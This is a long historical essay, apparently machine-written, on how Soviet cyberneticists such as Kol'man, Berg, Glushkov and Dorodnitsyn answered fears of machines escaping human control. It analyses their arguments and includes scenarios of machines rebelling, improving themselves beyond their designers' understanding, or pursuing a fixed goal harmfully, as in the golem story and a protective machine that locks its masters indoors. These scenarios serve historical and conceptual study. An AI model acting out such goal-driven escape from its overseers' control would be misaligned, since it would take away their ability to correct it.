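# How Soviet cyberneticists answered fears of machines escaping human control

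## What Soviet cyberneticists were asked, and why

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it after the Greek word for "steersman" and popularized it in a 1948 book. Soviet newspapers and philosophical journals denounced it as a pseudoscience in the early 1950s, but by 1961 the Communist Party was promoting it as a means of building communism. Between the mid-1950s and the 1980s, the Soviet mathematicians, engineers and philosophers who worked in the field were repeatedly asked, by the public and by each other, whether an intelligent machine could turn on people or escape their control.

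Some Soviet cyberneticists held that a machine has only the goals people give it. Others blamed capitalism for the danger, expected people and machines to work as one, argued that a machine cannot want to rebel, or saw nothing to fear in machines stronger than their makers. All of them were writing in the aftermath of a dispute over whether cybernetics was a science.

### Control and feedback

The mathematicians Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Aleksei Lyapunov gave the first sympathetic account of cybernetics in the Soviet press in a 1955 article. Flores (2022) published it in English in *Soviet Cybernetics*. They divided every automatically controlled system into a controller and the thing it controls. The controller sends signals to the controlled thing, such as a motor, which does work in response, using far more energy than the signals carry. Through feedback, information about what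 the motor has done returns to the controller, which uses it to work out the next signal. In the simplest case, the controller measures how far the motor is from the desired position and issues a correction in proportion to the error. In the most complex case, the controller is a brain that sends nerve impulses to a muscle and receives information about the arm's position from the senses.

Information travels round the loop, and the three men measured it by the logarithm of the number of equally likely messages that a source could have sent, so that a single choice between yes and no makes one unit. A relay in a computer is either on or off, and a nerve cell, in what they admitted was a simplified picture, either fires or rests. This similarity led them to compare a computer at work with a brain at work. They also pointed out that the size of a message's effect does not depend on its energy,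 since a telephone call can stop a factory or wish somebody a happy holiday.

The Russian word for control, *upravlenie*, is broader than the English one and covers steering a device, managing an enterprise and governing a country. In *Cybernetics*, an entry for a Soviet medical encyclopedia, Shreyder (1959) defined the subject as the science of the general laws of control processes, without specifying who or what does the controlling. In *Küberneetikast*, the Estonian version of a popular Moscow brochure, Grinilev (1960) began with the French physicist André-Marie Ampère, who in 1834 had reserved the name "cybernetics" for a future science of governing society. So a Soviet reader who asked whether people would keep control of machines was using a word that also described the work of ministries, and an author could stray into politics while answering.

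### The campaign of 1950–54

In January 1950 *Time* magazine's cover showed the Harvard Mark III, an early American computer, in military uniform with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) reports that Soviet journalists were desperate for material to fill their quota of anti-American propaganda. In May Boris Agapov, the science editor of *Literaturnaya gazeta*, told readers that the uniform showed whom American science served. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) reports that research libraries then took Wiener's book out of general circulation, and that apparently only secret military libraries kept copies. Headlines over the next few years included "Cybernetics—an American Pseudoscience" and "The Science of Modern Slaveholders".

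The most detailed attack was *Кому служит кибернетика* (1953), or "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", which an author signing as "Materialist" published in *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy), the country's leading philosophical journal. Wiener had predicted that a person of average ability or less would soon have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Materialist treated this prediction as a wish, arguing that capitalists feared the labour movement and dreamed of production without strikes or uprisings: "Machines instead of brains, machines without people!" Materialist also objected that workers who earned nothing could not buy what the machines made, and that capitalism could not exist without a working class, so Wiener was undermining capitalism itself.

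The charge about war was better supported, because Edmund Berkeley, an American writer on computers, had openly listed the laboratories that did computing for the US Army and Navy. The 1954 edition of the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy*, quoted by Peters, described cybernetics as an imperialist utopia of replacing "living, thinking man, fighting for his interests, by a machine", both in the factory and on the battlefield. On this reading, the machine was attractive because it would obey when a worker or soldier might not.

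Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, found that critics also made philosophical charges against cybernetics. They accused it of reducing life and society to mechanism and of believing in something immaterial, namely information, two charges that are hard to reconcile. They did not attack the computer. Materialist praised its speed and freedom from error, and noted that Soviet users were already doing well with it. Gerovitch explains this by two instructions that Soviet scientists had to obey at once, to "overtake and surpass" Western science and to "criticize and destroy" it. The computer builders gave up the philosophy but kept the machines, which were used in calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles. Keeping the machines required them to hold that the computer itself was neutral and served whichever society owned it. Several of the later replies about dangerous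 machines start from that doctrine.

The campaign was fairly mild by the standards of the time. Peters finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part in it, and compares it with the much harsher treatment of genetics. Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* ("On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR"), goes further and asks historians to revise the familiar story that Soviet philosophers persecuted cybernetics. Whether or not they do, the accusations were in print, and anyone who wanted to defend cybernetics had to deal with them.

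### How cybernetics came back

Kitov, an army engineer, came across Wiener's book in 1951 or 1952 (accounts differ) in the secret library of a bureau that was designing one of the first Soviet computers. He decided that it was serious science, drafted an article, and recruited Lyapunov, who had taught him, and then Sobolev, whose post as deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy made him awkward to attack. According to Peters, when they offered the article to *Voprosy filosofii*, the editors agreed to print it if the Party consented. The Party's science officials replied that attitudes to cybernetics did need to change, but gradually, and that some public talks should come first. Kitov and Lyapunov gave these talks in 1953 and 1954. Stalin's death in March 1953 helped. The article appeared in the summer of 1955, in the journal that had published Materialist's attack two years before.

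The editors followed it directly with "What Is Cybernetics?" by Ernest Kol'man, a Bolshevik philosopher who had long denounced mathematicians for ideological error and had by then spent time in a Stalinist labour camp. Few people would have been harder to accuse of being soft on the West. Kol'man had already argued in a 1954 lecture at Moscow State University that the enemy would hardly found institutes, hold congresses and publish magazines merely to discredit Soviet psychology, when cheaper propaganda was available. The argument is clever, but it shows only that Americans thought cybernetics useful. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov went further and suggested that foreign reactionaries might have deliberately stirred up the wrong interpretation of cybernetics to slow Soviet science down, though Peters doubts that they believed this.

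The comparison with human thought was the awkward part of defending cybernetics. The 1955 article defined the theory of computers as a theory of "self-organizing logical processes, similar to human thought processes". Without some such claim, cybernetics would have been a branch of engineering, but with it the authors had to explain where the similarity stopped. They wrote that machines would never replace the brain, any more than an excavator replaces hands, and that the brain's capacity for endless self-development would never be fully realized in a machine. Their reasons held for the machines of 1955 but may not have justified the word "never". For example, one failed part could stop a computer, while a brain could lose single cells and keep working.

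The defenders also replied in print to the charge that cybernetics set machines against people, before the wider public had begun to ask about hostile machines. They complained that the Soviet press had wrongly credited Wiener with the view that automata are fundamentally hostile to man and that machines ought to replace workers. Wiener had warned that machines could do harm where everything is for sale, and had called for a society that values human life in itself. Peters (2008), in *Betrothal and Betrayal*, shows how this reading recast an American mathematician as a near-Marxist critic of capitalism, and notes that the Russian word for "worker", *rabotnik*, closely resembles "robot".

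### Three fears that ran together

By the 1960s, the public was asking Soviet cyberneticists whether machines could reproduce themselves and evolve into much better machines as they did so. People also asked whether machines could feel joy or sadness, be dissatisfied or want something, and whether they could set themselves problems that their constructors never gave them. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov listed these as the questions he heard most often, in a text that opens Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis (1968), *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*. The collection's preface moves within a single sentence from feeling and thinking machines to the prospect of machines displacing people. Discussions of the subject commonly ran these ideas together, which obscures the differences between at least three separate fears.

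One fear is that machines will rebel. A machine can rebel only if it has an aim of its own that conflicts with ours, which is why so much of the Soviet discussion was about whether a machine could want anything.

People can fear being replaced by machines without assuming that the machines bear them any ill will. Wiener's average worker loses a living to a machine that does exactly what its owner tells it to, and the problem is who owns the machine and what happens to the worker. Kolmogorov's question about reproduction allows for a larger version of this fear, in which machines improve with each generation and leave humanity with nothing to do.

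Another fear was disastrous obedience, in which a machine does harm by carrying out its order. Berkeley had this in mind when he doubted that robots were dangerous in themselves but expected great danger once people hostile to society got control of them. Materialist quoted the passage and took "hostile" to mean communist. Wiener later argued, in 1960, that obedience could be disastrous even if nobody was hostile, because an order can fail to express what the person giving it wanted.

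Answering one of these fears may not answer the others. A machine without desires will not rebel, but it may still put a typist out of work or act on a badly worded instruction. A planned economy, in which the state owns most production and sets its targets, might find the typist another job, but it would not make the instruction clearer.

### Where people asked, and what an author could say

Official support came quickly once the Party changed its mind. In January 1959 Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer, became head of the Academy of Sciences' new Council for Cybernetics. Wiener visited Moscow in June 1960. Peters reports that about a thousand specialists attended a Moscow conference on the philosophical problems of cybernetics in June 1962. Besides Berg, Kol'man and Kolmogorov, two other men figure prominently in the argument about machines. Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, an applied mathematician,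 directed the Academy's Computing Centre in Moscow. Viktor Glushkov, also a mathematician, ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev and proposed OGAS, a nationwide computer network for managing the economy.

Much of the argument took place in public lectures, cheap brochures and popular magazines. Berg and Kol'man also edited collections for general readers. *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics* (1963) begins with Kolmogorov's theses on artificial life and thought and ends with an article by Berg on putting cybernetics at the service of communism. Their 1968 collection, edited with V. D. Pekelis, included both mathematicians and science fiction writers, among them the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. The US Army commissioned an English translation in 1970, but it omits some of the articles and is rough enough that its wording is only a loose guide to the Russian.

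How much an author could say depended partly on who was watching. Kolmogorov lectured on "Automata and Life" on 6 April 1961, and N. G. Rychkova, a colleague at Moscow State University, prepared a popular summary for the youth magazine *Tekhnika—molodezhi*. The summary caused enough alarm that Berg sent an inquiry. In his reply, *Письмо А. И. Бергу* (1961), Kolmogorov defended it and guessed that the real cause of the alarm was his ideas. He also said the editors had agreed to listen to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, if Keldysh found it quite inadmissible to print a popular version before a solid scholarly one. The magazine ran the piece that autumn. Kolmogorov sent a copy of the letter to Lyapunov with a note wondering whether it had been wise to include his fourth point, that the real successes of cybernetics were far more modest than popular writers made out. He did not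 explain the worry, but presumably opponents of cybernetics could have used such an admission, made in a letter to the subject's chief patron.

Official philosophy set a different kind of limit. Dialectical materialism held that mind arises from matter but differs from it in kind. In their preface, Berg and colleagues concluded that it was an error to deny the essential difference between the living and the non-living, and equally an error to separate them completely and deny that life had a natural origin. They added that intelligence has no meaning outside society. These views made it hard to take seriously a machine with a will of its own. Yet the doctrine could also support the other side, since a materialist who believes that matter once produced mind cannot easily rule out that people could make it do so again by design. Friedrich Engels had defined life as the form of existence of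 protein bodies. Kolmogorov called this definition progressive and correct for life on Earth, then asked for a more general one.

Within those limits, authors could contradict each other openly. In 1961 Kolmogorov allowed that people could in principle build thinking beings. A year later Berg wrote that machines do not think and never will, and the two then appeared in the same book. Criticizing the people in charge was more dangerous. In 1959 Kitov sent the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a plan for a national computer network and began it by criticizing the leadership of the Defence Ministry. According to the short biography of Kitov that Flores includes, Khrushchev's officials passed the plan to that same ministry for review. The Party expelled Kitov, and he lost the computing centre he had founded.

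## The reply that people set a machine's goals

When people asked whether machines would turn on their makers, several leading Soviet cyberneticists answered that people build machines and decide what the machines are for. Kol'man, Berg and Glushkov took this to mean that a machine has no purpose of its own and so cannot rebel. Dorodnitsyn believed that a machine could have a will and even oppose people, but he expected its builders to make it loyal.

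Kol'man and Dorodnitsyn offer different kinds of reassurance. If Kol'man is right, the idea of a rebellious machine rests on a misunderstanding of what machines are, and nobody has to do anything to prevent a rebellion. Dorodnitsyn's reply is reassuring only if somebody designs machines to be loyal and the design works.

### Machines with no purpose of their own

Kolmogorov ended his article "Cybernetics" in the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* by writing that even the most complex machines "fulfill only auxiliary operations in agreement with purposes, established by man". Kol'man quoted the line ten years later in the collection that Berg and colleagues edited. The US Army translation dates it to 1955, but the article appeared in volume 51, a supplement to the encyclopedia's second edition, which came out in 1958. By then Soviet authors had been defending cybernetics in print for three years,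 so the line looks more like a considered description than an emergency defence, though a cautious author might still have wanted a safe last sentence.

Kol'man had argued the same way since 1955. In *Co je to kybernetika* (Kolman, 1956), the Czech translation of his article "What Is Cybernetics?", he wrote that a machine can never calculate by itself, because a person has to give it a program. He found support in Marx, who had called locomotives, railways and telegraphs organs of the human brain, made by human hands. Kol'man took Marx to mean that people can extend the brain, within limits, just as a tool extends the hand. An organ has no purpose apart from the body it belongs to, so in this view the question of a computer acting against people hardly arises. On the last page of the article, though, Kol'man reported that computers could already do part of their own programming. He welcomed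 this as a sign of better machines to come and did not return to his claim that a person has to give a machine its program.

Kolman also described a toy that an English firm hired out to schools. It was an aluminium box divided into 25 cells, with an iron mouse in one cell and a piece of iron "bacon" in the farthest. On the first run the mouse blundered from cell to cell and took 120 seconds to reach the bacon. On the second it took the shortest route and arrived in 15 seconds. The firm's brochure said that the machine had acquired a conditioned reflex. Kolman thought this ridiculous, but he accepted that lasting electrical connections had formed inside it. The machine had found the route without being given it, but a person had decided that the mouse should end up at the bacon. According to the first version of the reply, people choose the goals of all machines, however clever the machines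 become, though a machine may work out how to reach its goal.

In *O některých problémech kybernetiky*, Berg (1960) also made given goals part of the definition of control. Berg wrote that in every case of control, the controlling organ, whether a human brain or an automaton, processes the information it receives according to goals and tasks it has already been given. Berg concluded that automata serve man, not the reverse, and complained that some sociologists and economists underrated this.

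Berg was thinking mainly of factories, and his remarks about them include conditions that the slogan leaves out. He wrote that new equipment is useful only when the people in charge of it are qualified and know what it can do. A programmed lathe works better when its instructions are more logical and expert. Anyone who wants to control a complex process has to know its final goal and how its parts affect one another. If the people managing an automaton don't meet these conditions, it may serve people badly even though people set its goal.

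*Cybernetics a Powerful Factor in Scientific Technical Progress* (Glushkov 1963) describes a railway-planning problem in which the people who set the goal could not have found the answer themselves. Engineers planning a line can spend more on digging to get gentler slopes, which make the trains cheaper to run, or spend less on digging and more on running the trains. In 1961 Glushkov's computing centre in Kiev and a transport institute wrote a program to find the route with the lowest total cost. The institute's engineers needed many months to plan a thousand kilometres of track and could compare only some of the variants. The computer took two hours, and its routes were on average 10 per cent cheaper. On a thousand kilometres of track, that saved ten million roubles, more than the state had ever spent on the computing centre.

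People chose the quantity the computer was to minimize, and in that sense they were in charge, but they could not have checked the result by going through the alternatives. This did not trouble Glushkov, who wrote that machines would always remain products of human labour, however perfect they became. He dismissed talk in the West of a "society" of machines that would destroy mankind, but his main reason was that relations between people and machines depend on the social order.

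### From "people caused it" to "people command it"

In their preface, Berg and colleagues argued that cybernetic devices do intellectual work only because man created them to a specific design and with a specific purpose, which he included in their program. By 1968 a defender of human control could no longer argue that machines were too rigid to be dangerous. A French physiologist, Kossa, had declared in 1955 that a machine could not go beyond a fixed framework, learn, or pass from the concrete to the abstract, but Berg and colleagues judged most of this groundless by the time they wrote.

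They then applied this argument to harder and harder cases. They maintained that it holds for a machine that writes its own program to solve a problem, for one that allows for random changes in its surroundings, and for one that finds a shorter method after solving a number of related problems. They said it also holds for machines that correct their own faults or refuse a wrongly stated problem, and even in the "almost fantastic case" of machines that reproduce themselves or build improved versions. Kol'man made the same argument in his own article for the collection, adding that machines put forward scientific hypotheses only because somebody programmed them to. Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist, had given Wiener a very similar answer in 1960.

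The argument seems to be this:

1. Whatever a machine does, it does because of its design and its program. This includes learning, reprogramming itself and reproducing.
2. People made the design and the first program, and they had a purpose in doing so.
3. So people are the ultimate cause of whatever a machine does.
4. So whatever a machine does, it does for purposes that people set.

The first three lines are plausible, but the fourth does not follow from them. Line 3 is about where the machine's behaviour came from, while line 4 is about whether people intend and command that behaviour. In an ordinary programming error, the programmer wrote the faulty instruction for a purpose and caused what the machine then does, but did not want it to happen and may not be able to stop it. The editors' phrase "only because" obscures this difference. Machines do what they do only because people designed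 them, but reassuring a worried reader requires the much stronger claim that machines do only what people designed them to do.

How much the gap matters depends on the machine. People can usually look at the answer and reject it when a machine writes a program for a problem they have posed. But when machines build improved machines, the original designers did not make the later designs and may not understand them. It is also unclear why the later machines should keep the original purpose, and Kolmogorov remarked in the same book that aims change during evolution.

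The machine that refuses a problem is an odd example for the editors to choose. Kol'man had described the mechanism in 1955. If somebody states the problem wrongly, or the errors grow beyond a set limit, the machine gives a signal and stops. This is what the designer wanted, but the operator who wanted an answer doesn't get one. Refusal is a sensible safety device, but it shows that the "man" who sets the purposes may be several people, since the machine's designer, programmer, owner and operator can all be different. The argument doesn't establish whose purposes count when they disagree.

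Kol'man's article contains an even more awkward example. He quoted Wiener's account of the legend of Rabbi Lev ben Betsalel, who made a clay servant, the golem, to chop wood and carry water. The rabbi brought it to life by placing a note with the name of God in its mouth. One day he went out and forgot to remove the note, and the golem chopped up his furniture and flooded his rooms. It then threatened the whole region until the rabbi destroyed it. Up to the flood, at least, the golem had only the purposes the rabbi had given it, which were to chop and to carry water. Kol'man did not discuss this, because he attributed the danger that worried Wiener to capitalism.

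He did offer two reasons for thinking that people would stay in charge. He wrote that man "will always stand near the cradle", however much "free run" people give to machines. This repeats line 3, and it does not support his conclusion, because standing by a child's cradle gives nobody control over the adult. He added that automata perform only physical actions, which people alone interpret as ideas. He may well be right that a column of figures is a calculation only for somebody who can read it. But the fear was about the physical actions, and their effects, such as the water on the rabbi's floor, do not depend on anyone interpreting them.

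The editors printed Kol'man's article straight after Kolmogorov's, under the heading "Machine cannot live, and mold cannot think!" (Kolmogorov had suggested that a highly organized alien might look like mould on a rock.) Kol'man was quoting Kolmogorov's 1958 encyclopedia article against his 1961 lecture, but the two do not really conflict. The line from the encyclopedia describes the machines of the time, while the lecture leaves open whether some future machine could set itself problems that its constructors had not given it. Kol'man replied that no such machine existed, which was a fair point in 1968. He also wanted to argue that none ever would, but a survey of existing machines could not show that.

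Kol'man's best attempt was an argument from history. He wrote that people are products of natural evolution and machines are products of social labour, that their materials differ, and that the time scales are too far apart to compare. This is all true, but it shows only that people and machines have had different pasts. To conclude that a machine can never acquire an aim, he would also have to show that aims can come only from natural evolution or from somebody who already has them.

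K. Trincher, a biologist, came closer to supplying the missing premise in another article in the collection. He argued that, by the second law of thermodynamics, a machine wears out as it runs, including the parts that hold its program. It can take spare components from its surroundings but not instructions, because the surroundings are chaotic. If Trincher is right, a machine can lose the purposes its makers gave it but can never pick up new ones. However, a working machine's surroundings are often orderly. The maze in the aluminium box was, and the machine's circuits picked up a route from it that nobody had programmed into them. Trincher would need to explain why a machine can pick up a route but not an aim.

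The editors also argued that if science ever grew artificial organisms with some kind of mental life, there would hardly be any basis for calling them machines. This protects the claim that machines have no purposes of their own, because anything with its own purposes would no longer count as a machine. But it doesn't address a reader's fear of the artificial organisms. A few pages later in the same book, Kolmogorov complained about this kind of argument, calling it hardly intelligent to hide from interesting questions behind a forced limit on terminology.

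In his contribution, Konrad Fiałkowski, a Polish scientist and science fiction writer, considered the difficult case of machines that could pose problems their designers had not foreseen and improve themselves through experience. If such machines appeared, he wrote, living with them would become "problem No. 1 in our civilization". He thought a struggle between people and machines was unlikely, since people would have time to notice the danger first.

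### Dorodnitsyn's loyal machine

Dorodnitsyn's five-page "Machines of the Future", in the collection that Berg and colleagues edited, opens with much the same point as the preface. He pointed out that a 500,000-kilowatt machine does the physical work of five million people and nobody is afraid of it. He wrote that computers replaced some mental work, but for the time being they had no will and did only what people ordered.

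He then argued that these limits could be overcome. Designers could already give a machine senses by fitting it with devices that respond to light, sound and heat. Mathematicians were working on recognition, and some machines could recognize printed letters and sounds. A designer could link what a machine recognized to particular emotions, so that it would act according to how it judged its situation. It could even have a will, by which Dorodnitsyn meant that its program would include "a specific goal for the existence of a given machine".

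Dorodnitsyn thought Marxism supported all of this. He reasoned that if mental processes have a material basis, people can understand and reproduce them. Since processes can also run faster in a machine than in a living body, people could build an artificial brain better than their own. He thus predicted a machine with a mind on the basis of the same official materialism that other Soviet authors used to deny that one could exist. He also accepted that, as a consequence, machines that oppose man are possible in principle.

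The machines in the preface already have wills by Dorodnitsyn's definition, since their makers have put a purpose in the program. Part of the disagreement is therefore about words. But Dorodnitsyn also had in mind a goal that the machine would keep from task to task throughout its existence, and he could imagine that goal being the wrong one.

Dorodnitsyn was not afraid, because he thought it a mistake to confuse an abstract possibility with a real one. Large collectives build machines in real life, unlike in novels, where a lone genius such as Captain Nemo builds a super-machine in secret. He gave the example of Sergei Lebedev, a computer designer he greatly admired, who could have done nothing without the staff of many large institutes. He wrote that it would hardly be possible to plunge them all into "collective suicide".

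He conceded that groups and even states might still want to use machines against mankind wherever society was divided into hostile classes. But he expected humanity to curb such machines, as it had curbed earlier ones. Aircraft and rockets, he wrote, had first been used in war and later put to useful work, and the atomic power station had followed the atomic bomb. He also supposed that thinking robots would arrive only when society was much better than it was in the 1960s, though he did not explain why.

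Dorodnitsyn argued in the article that people could reliably keep a machine with a will subordinate, and so prevent it from becoming an enemy, by giving it the right structure of purposes from the very beginning. He compared it to a clever dog, which serves its master conscientiously, goes on loving him when he beats it, and will sacrifice itself for him. He cited Chekhov's story "Kashtanka", in which a dog leaves a kind master for a worse one because she became attached to the worse one first. Attachment is in the dog's program, he wrote, and people can fully reproduce this emotion in a machine.

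He also had a theory of why designers would choose to do so. The most basic human purpose is self-preservation, an instinct that natural selection has strengthened over billions of years. People cannot get rid of it, so it will guide them when they build machines. They will give the machine the same main purpose, but direct it towards preserving its masters.

The engineer then does not have to list the right action for every situation, because the machine uses feedback to find its own path to the main purpose. Dorodnitsyn expected emotions to make the machine more effective, because nature gave people emotions to help them reach their aims quickly when time and information are short. The machine he recommended is faster and perhaps cleverer than its masters, has feelings, and is free to choose its methods, with only its purpose fixed. He concluded that the prospect would frighten only people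 with a low opinion of the human intellect and will.

This argument is better than the one in the preface because it gives designers something to do, and readers can examine the ways it can fail.

### Kashtanka's two masters

Dogs are good evidence that an animal with desires of its own can be devoted to a member of another species. Having a will therefore does not by itself mean wanting to be free, and an intelligent creature need not resent its master.

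The dog example is much weaker evidence that engineers can produce the same devotion on purpose. Dorodnitsyn wrote that attachment is "placed in his program", but nobody wrote a dog's program. People bred dogs over thousands of years by keeping the animals that behaved well and getting rid of many that did not, without needing to know what attachment was or how the brain produced it. Dorodnitsyn's designers have to know this because they must put attachment in from the very beginning. In the same collection, Kolmogorov admitted that nobody had yet defined "will" or "emotion" exactly, although he was sure that somebody could.

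Designers could perhaps breed machines instead. But a breeder trying to get gentle dogs will produce some that bite, and can accept this because dogs are weaker than the people around them. Breeding seems riskier for machines with better brains than the breeder's. Dorodnitsyn's other example from nature has the same problem, because nobody designed the instinct of self-preservation either. By his own account, natural selection produced it.

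Kashtanka is a strange example for this argument. In Chekhov's story she belongs to a hard-drinking joiner, whose son amuses himself by letting her swallow meat on a string and then pulling it out. She gets lost, and a circus clown takes her in, feeds her well and trains her. At her first performance she hears her old masters in the audience and runs back to them. Dorodnitsyn admired the strength of this bond, and a similar one could be useful in a machine. The clown could not win Kashtanka over with better food, and a thief might find it just as hard to get a machine built like her to serve him.

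But she is loyal to the joiner whether or not he deserves it. A machine like her would belong to whoever reached it first, even if a better master came along later. Dorodnitsyn had already allowed that some states might want to harm mankind, and machines loyal to those states would be very dangerous to everybody else. Perfect loyalty removes the fear that machines will rebel, but it makes a machine that obeys the wrong person more dangerous.

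Dorodnitsyn's protection against this is a condition he mentions almost in passing. The creators of machines will design them to be loyal "if they are normal, human people". He relied on the size of the collectives to keep out the madman, and a madman working alone would probably struggle to build a thinking machine. But large organizations built the first ballistic missiles and atomic bombs, and built them for war. The staff of an institute might well refuse to commit suicide together, but they could still build something whose danger none of them saw, especially if each of them worked on a small part of it. Peaceful uses came later, but in 1968 the world still had atomic bombs as well as nuclear power stations.

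Dorodnitsyn's account of why designers would protect everyone also has a gap. He called the instinct of self-preservation a purpose of humanity, and argued from it that machines would look after their "masters". But that instinct makes a person want to stay alive. It gives a designer a reason to build a machine that protects the designer, and perhaps the designer's family or country, but no reason to protect people in other countries.

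Even designers who are normal and mean to protect everybody have to rely on feedback, which Dorodnitsyn said would guide the machine to its main purpose. A dog can protect its master in only a few ways, such as barking, biting and fetching help. A machine with a better brain than its master's would have many more, and the master might object to some of them. For example, it might keep people indoors to make accidents less likely. Feedback would not correct this, because it reduces the difference between what the machine achieves and the purpose in its program. A machine that kept its masters alive by locking them in would register no difference.

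In 1955, Kolman had explained feedback with a much simpler device, James Watt's governor. It measures a steam engine's speed and adjusts the valve to hold that speed at a set value, so nobody has to work the valve by hand. The governor cannot detect whether somebody set the wrong speed.

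## The reply that the danger comes from capitalism

Several Soviet writers on cybernetics thought a machine becomes dangerous when its owner wants to use it against other people. They argued that the important question was who controls the machine, since a steam engine's governor, for example, holds whatever speed someone has set. In their view, capitalists have reasons to use machines against people because they make money by employing fewer workers and by selling weapons. Those reasons would disappear if everybody owned the machines together. Kol'man defended this view from the 1950s to the late 1960s, mostly in arguments with Wiener.

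### The hours a machine saves

Suppose a new machine lets a hundred people do a day's work in half a day. The owner can dismiss fifty of them or send everybody home at lunchtime on full pay. An owner who shortens hours will pay more in wages than a competitor who dismisses workers, and may go out of business, so even a kind owner offers the workers little protection. If the hundred people own the factory themselves and have no competitor to fear, they can use the same machine to give themselves more leisure.

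Kol'man does not give this example, but his claims about automation depend on this kind of reasoning. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) tried to predict what automation would do to society. E. G. Panfilov's Russian translation appeared in 1958 as *Cybernetics and Society*. Kol'man edited it and wrote a long preface, which a publisher in Tbilisi kept in the Georgian edition, *Kibernetika da sazogadoeba* (1961).

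Kol'man wrote there that under capitalism, automating factories, transport and offices puts people out of work and so undermines capitalist society. Under socialism, he argued, the same devices free people from exhausting and monotonous labour and sharply shorten the working day. They also help turn a worker who has to keep up with a conveyor belt into an engineer or a technician who adjusts the machines. Kol'man accused Wiener of treating the unhealthy effects of automation under capitalism as true of society in general.

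Wiener and Kol'man largely agreed about what would happen in America. Wiener had predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), people at the time considered this forecast overblown. Kol'man accepted it for the capitalist world but objected to Wiener's remedy. In the second edition of the book, after two important meetings with businessmen, Wiener was more hopeful that they understood their social responsibilities. Kol'man replied that if these gentlemen had decided to curb their appetites a little, it was because rising unemployment had made them afraid of losing everything. Wiener wanted the new technology to give people more leisure and a richer spiritual life, not only to make profits. Kol'man quoted this wish approvingly and added that only a socialist revolution could fulfil it.

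Kol'man was right to doubt that appeals to conscience would be enough, since owners who listen lose out to their competitors. But he concluded very quickly that only a revolution would work. He did not consider trade unions, legal limits on working hours or unemployment benefits, which can also change what happens to the fifty people.

It is also unclear whether common ownership would produce the shorter day. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov ended their 1955 article by promising that automation in a socialist society would make human labour easier and more productive. That does not guarantee shorter hours, because a country can use an hour saved for leisure or for making more steel. The workers in the imaginary factory make that choice themselves, but in a planned economy a ministry might make it for them, and a ministry short of steel may not want them to work a shorter day.

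### Moving cybernetics to the other side

Materialist had already made much of this argument in 1953, to condemn cybernetics. *Кому служит кибернетика* opens by complaining about Western sociologists who blamed technology for wars, unemployment and economic crises. Some wanted to destroy the machines and return to a primitive life, while others expected machines to cure all of capitalism's problems. Materialist thought both groups treated technology as a mystical force, and argued that the economic system determines which technologies people develop and what they use them for. Materialist's example was the idea that the atomic bomb had become a "world dictator" that determined how society would develop. This idea cleared capitalists of responsibility for wars and the cost of living.

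This is a good point, and it does not depend on Marxism. When people claim that a technology leaves them no choice, they are often concealing a decision that somebody made.

Materialist had treated the computer as a neutral tool and cybernetics as a capitalist ideology. From 1955 the defenders of cybernetics treated it as neutral too, and blamed capitalists for misusing it. Peters quotes the historian David Holloway's observation that the defenders now used the same hostile picture of capitalism that critics had used against cybernetics. In his preface Kol'man wrote that some Soviet philosophers had been wrong to call cybernetics a pseudoscience merely because idealist philosophers had attached themselves to it.

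The information theorist Ilia Novik, whom Peters quotes, said that the critics of the early 1950s had berated cybernetics with "indifference and even fatigue". If so, few of them can have cared much about the details, which may have made the change easier. In 1961 Khrushchev told the Party's Twenty-Second Congress that it was imperative to use cybernetics more widely in planning, accounting and management. The popular press began to call computers "machines of communism". Materialist had asked in a title whom cybernetics served, and Berg launched a series of volumes called *Cybernetics—in the Service of Communism*.

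In 1961 the Georgian publisher told readers that Wiener had failed to see that capitalism was the main obstacle to science. It said that what he dreamed of would come true in the Soviet Union. The editors also warned that some of Kol'man's three-year-old claims about cybernetics were not definitive.

Soviet authors used nearly the same argument to condemn cybernetics in 1953 and to praise it in 1958. The argument may still be right, since a tool can be harmful in one society and useful in another. But using it both ways suggests that they did not base either verdict on a close look at the machines. An author who already believes that the danger comes from the social order has little reason to ask whether some machines are harder to control than others.

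### Computers and war

Kol'man treated war much as he had treated unemployment. Wiener had written that both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world. Kol'man answered that the two countries had opposite doctrines and so must have opposite aims, with the Soviet Union's peaceful and America's predatory. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had reduced its armed forces and was not surrounding America with military bases. Kol'man joked that if Wiener had concluded that Russia might be the enemy, the logical machine that had helped him must have a serious defect.

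The careers of the Soviet computer builders do not fit this account well. According to the biography of Kitov in Flores, Kitov wrote his 1952 thesis on programming ballistics calculations for long-range missiles, and the Defence Ministry computing centre he founded calculated the paths of ballistic missiles and the first satellites. The national network he proposed in 1959 would have managed the economy in peacetime and switched rapidly to military work in a war. He wanted to put its main centres in protected bunkers.

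Kol'man could have replied that a socialist country needs missiles because capitalist countries threaten it. But then common ownership could keep computers out of war only after it had spread to every powerful country. Dorodnitsyn relied on a similar hope when he wrote that only societies divided into hostile classes would want to use machines against mankind. Until then, a missile guided by a commonly owned computer would be as dangerous as any other.

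### The technicians' revolt

Kol'man returned to Wiener in the 1968 collection that Berg and colleagues edited. He took the golem story from a lecture that also compared it with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* *Robot Makes Free*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, explains that the play introduced the word "robot" for a race of artificial humans who turn against their creators.

In the passage that Kol'man quoted, though, Wiener went on to worry about a revolt by people. He reasoned that machines could build better and better machines, but that the most complex ones break down easily. He thought they would need technicians far more educated than assembly-line workers, and that the more educated people are, the less willing they are to submit to others. He concluded that society was in serious danger of falling apart. The US Army translation makes this danger depend on the machines not revolting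 too, which is hard to follow. The intended meaning in Russian was presumably that the danger is serious even if the machines never revolt.

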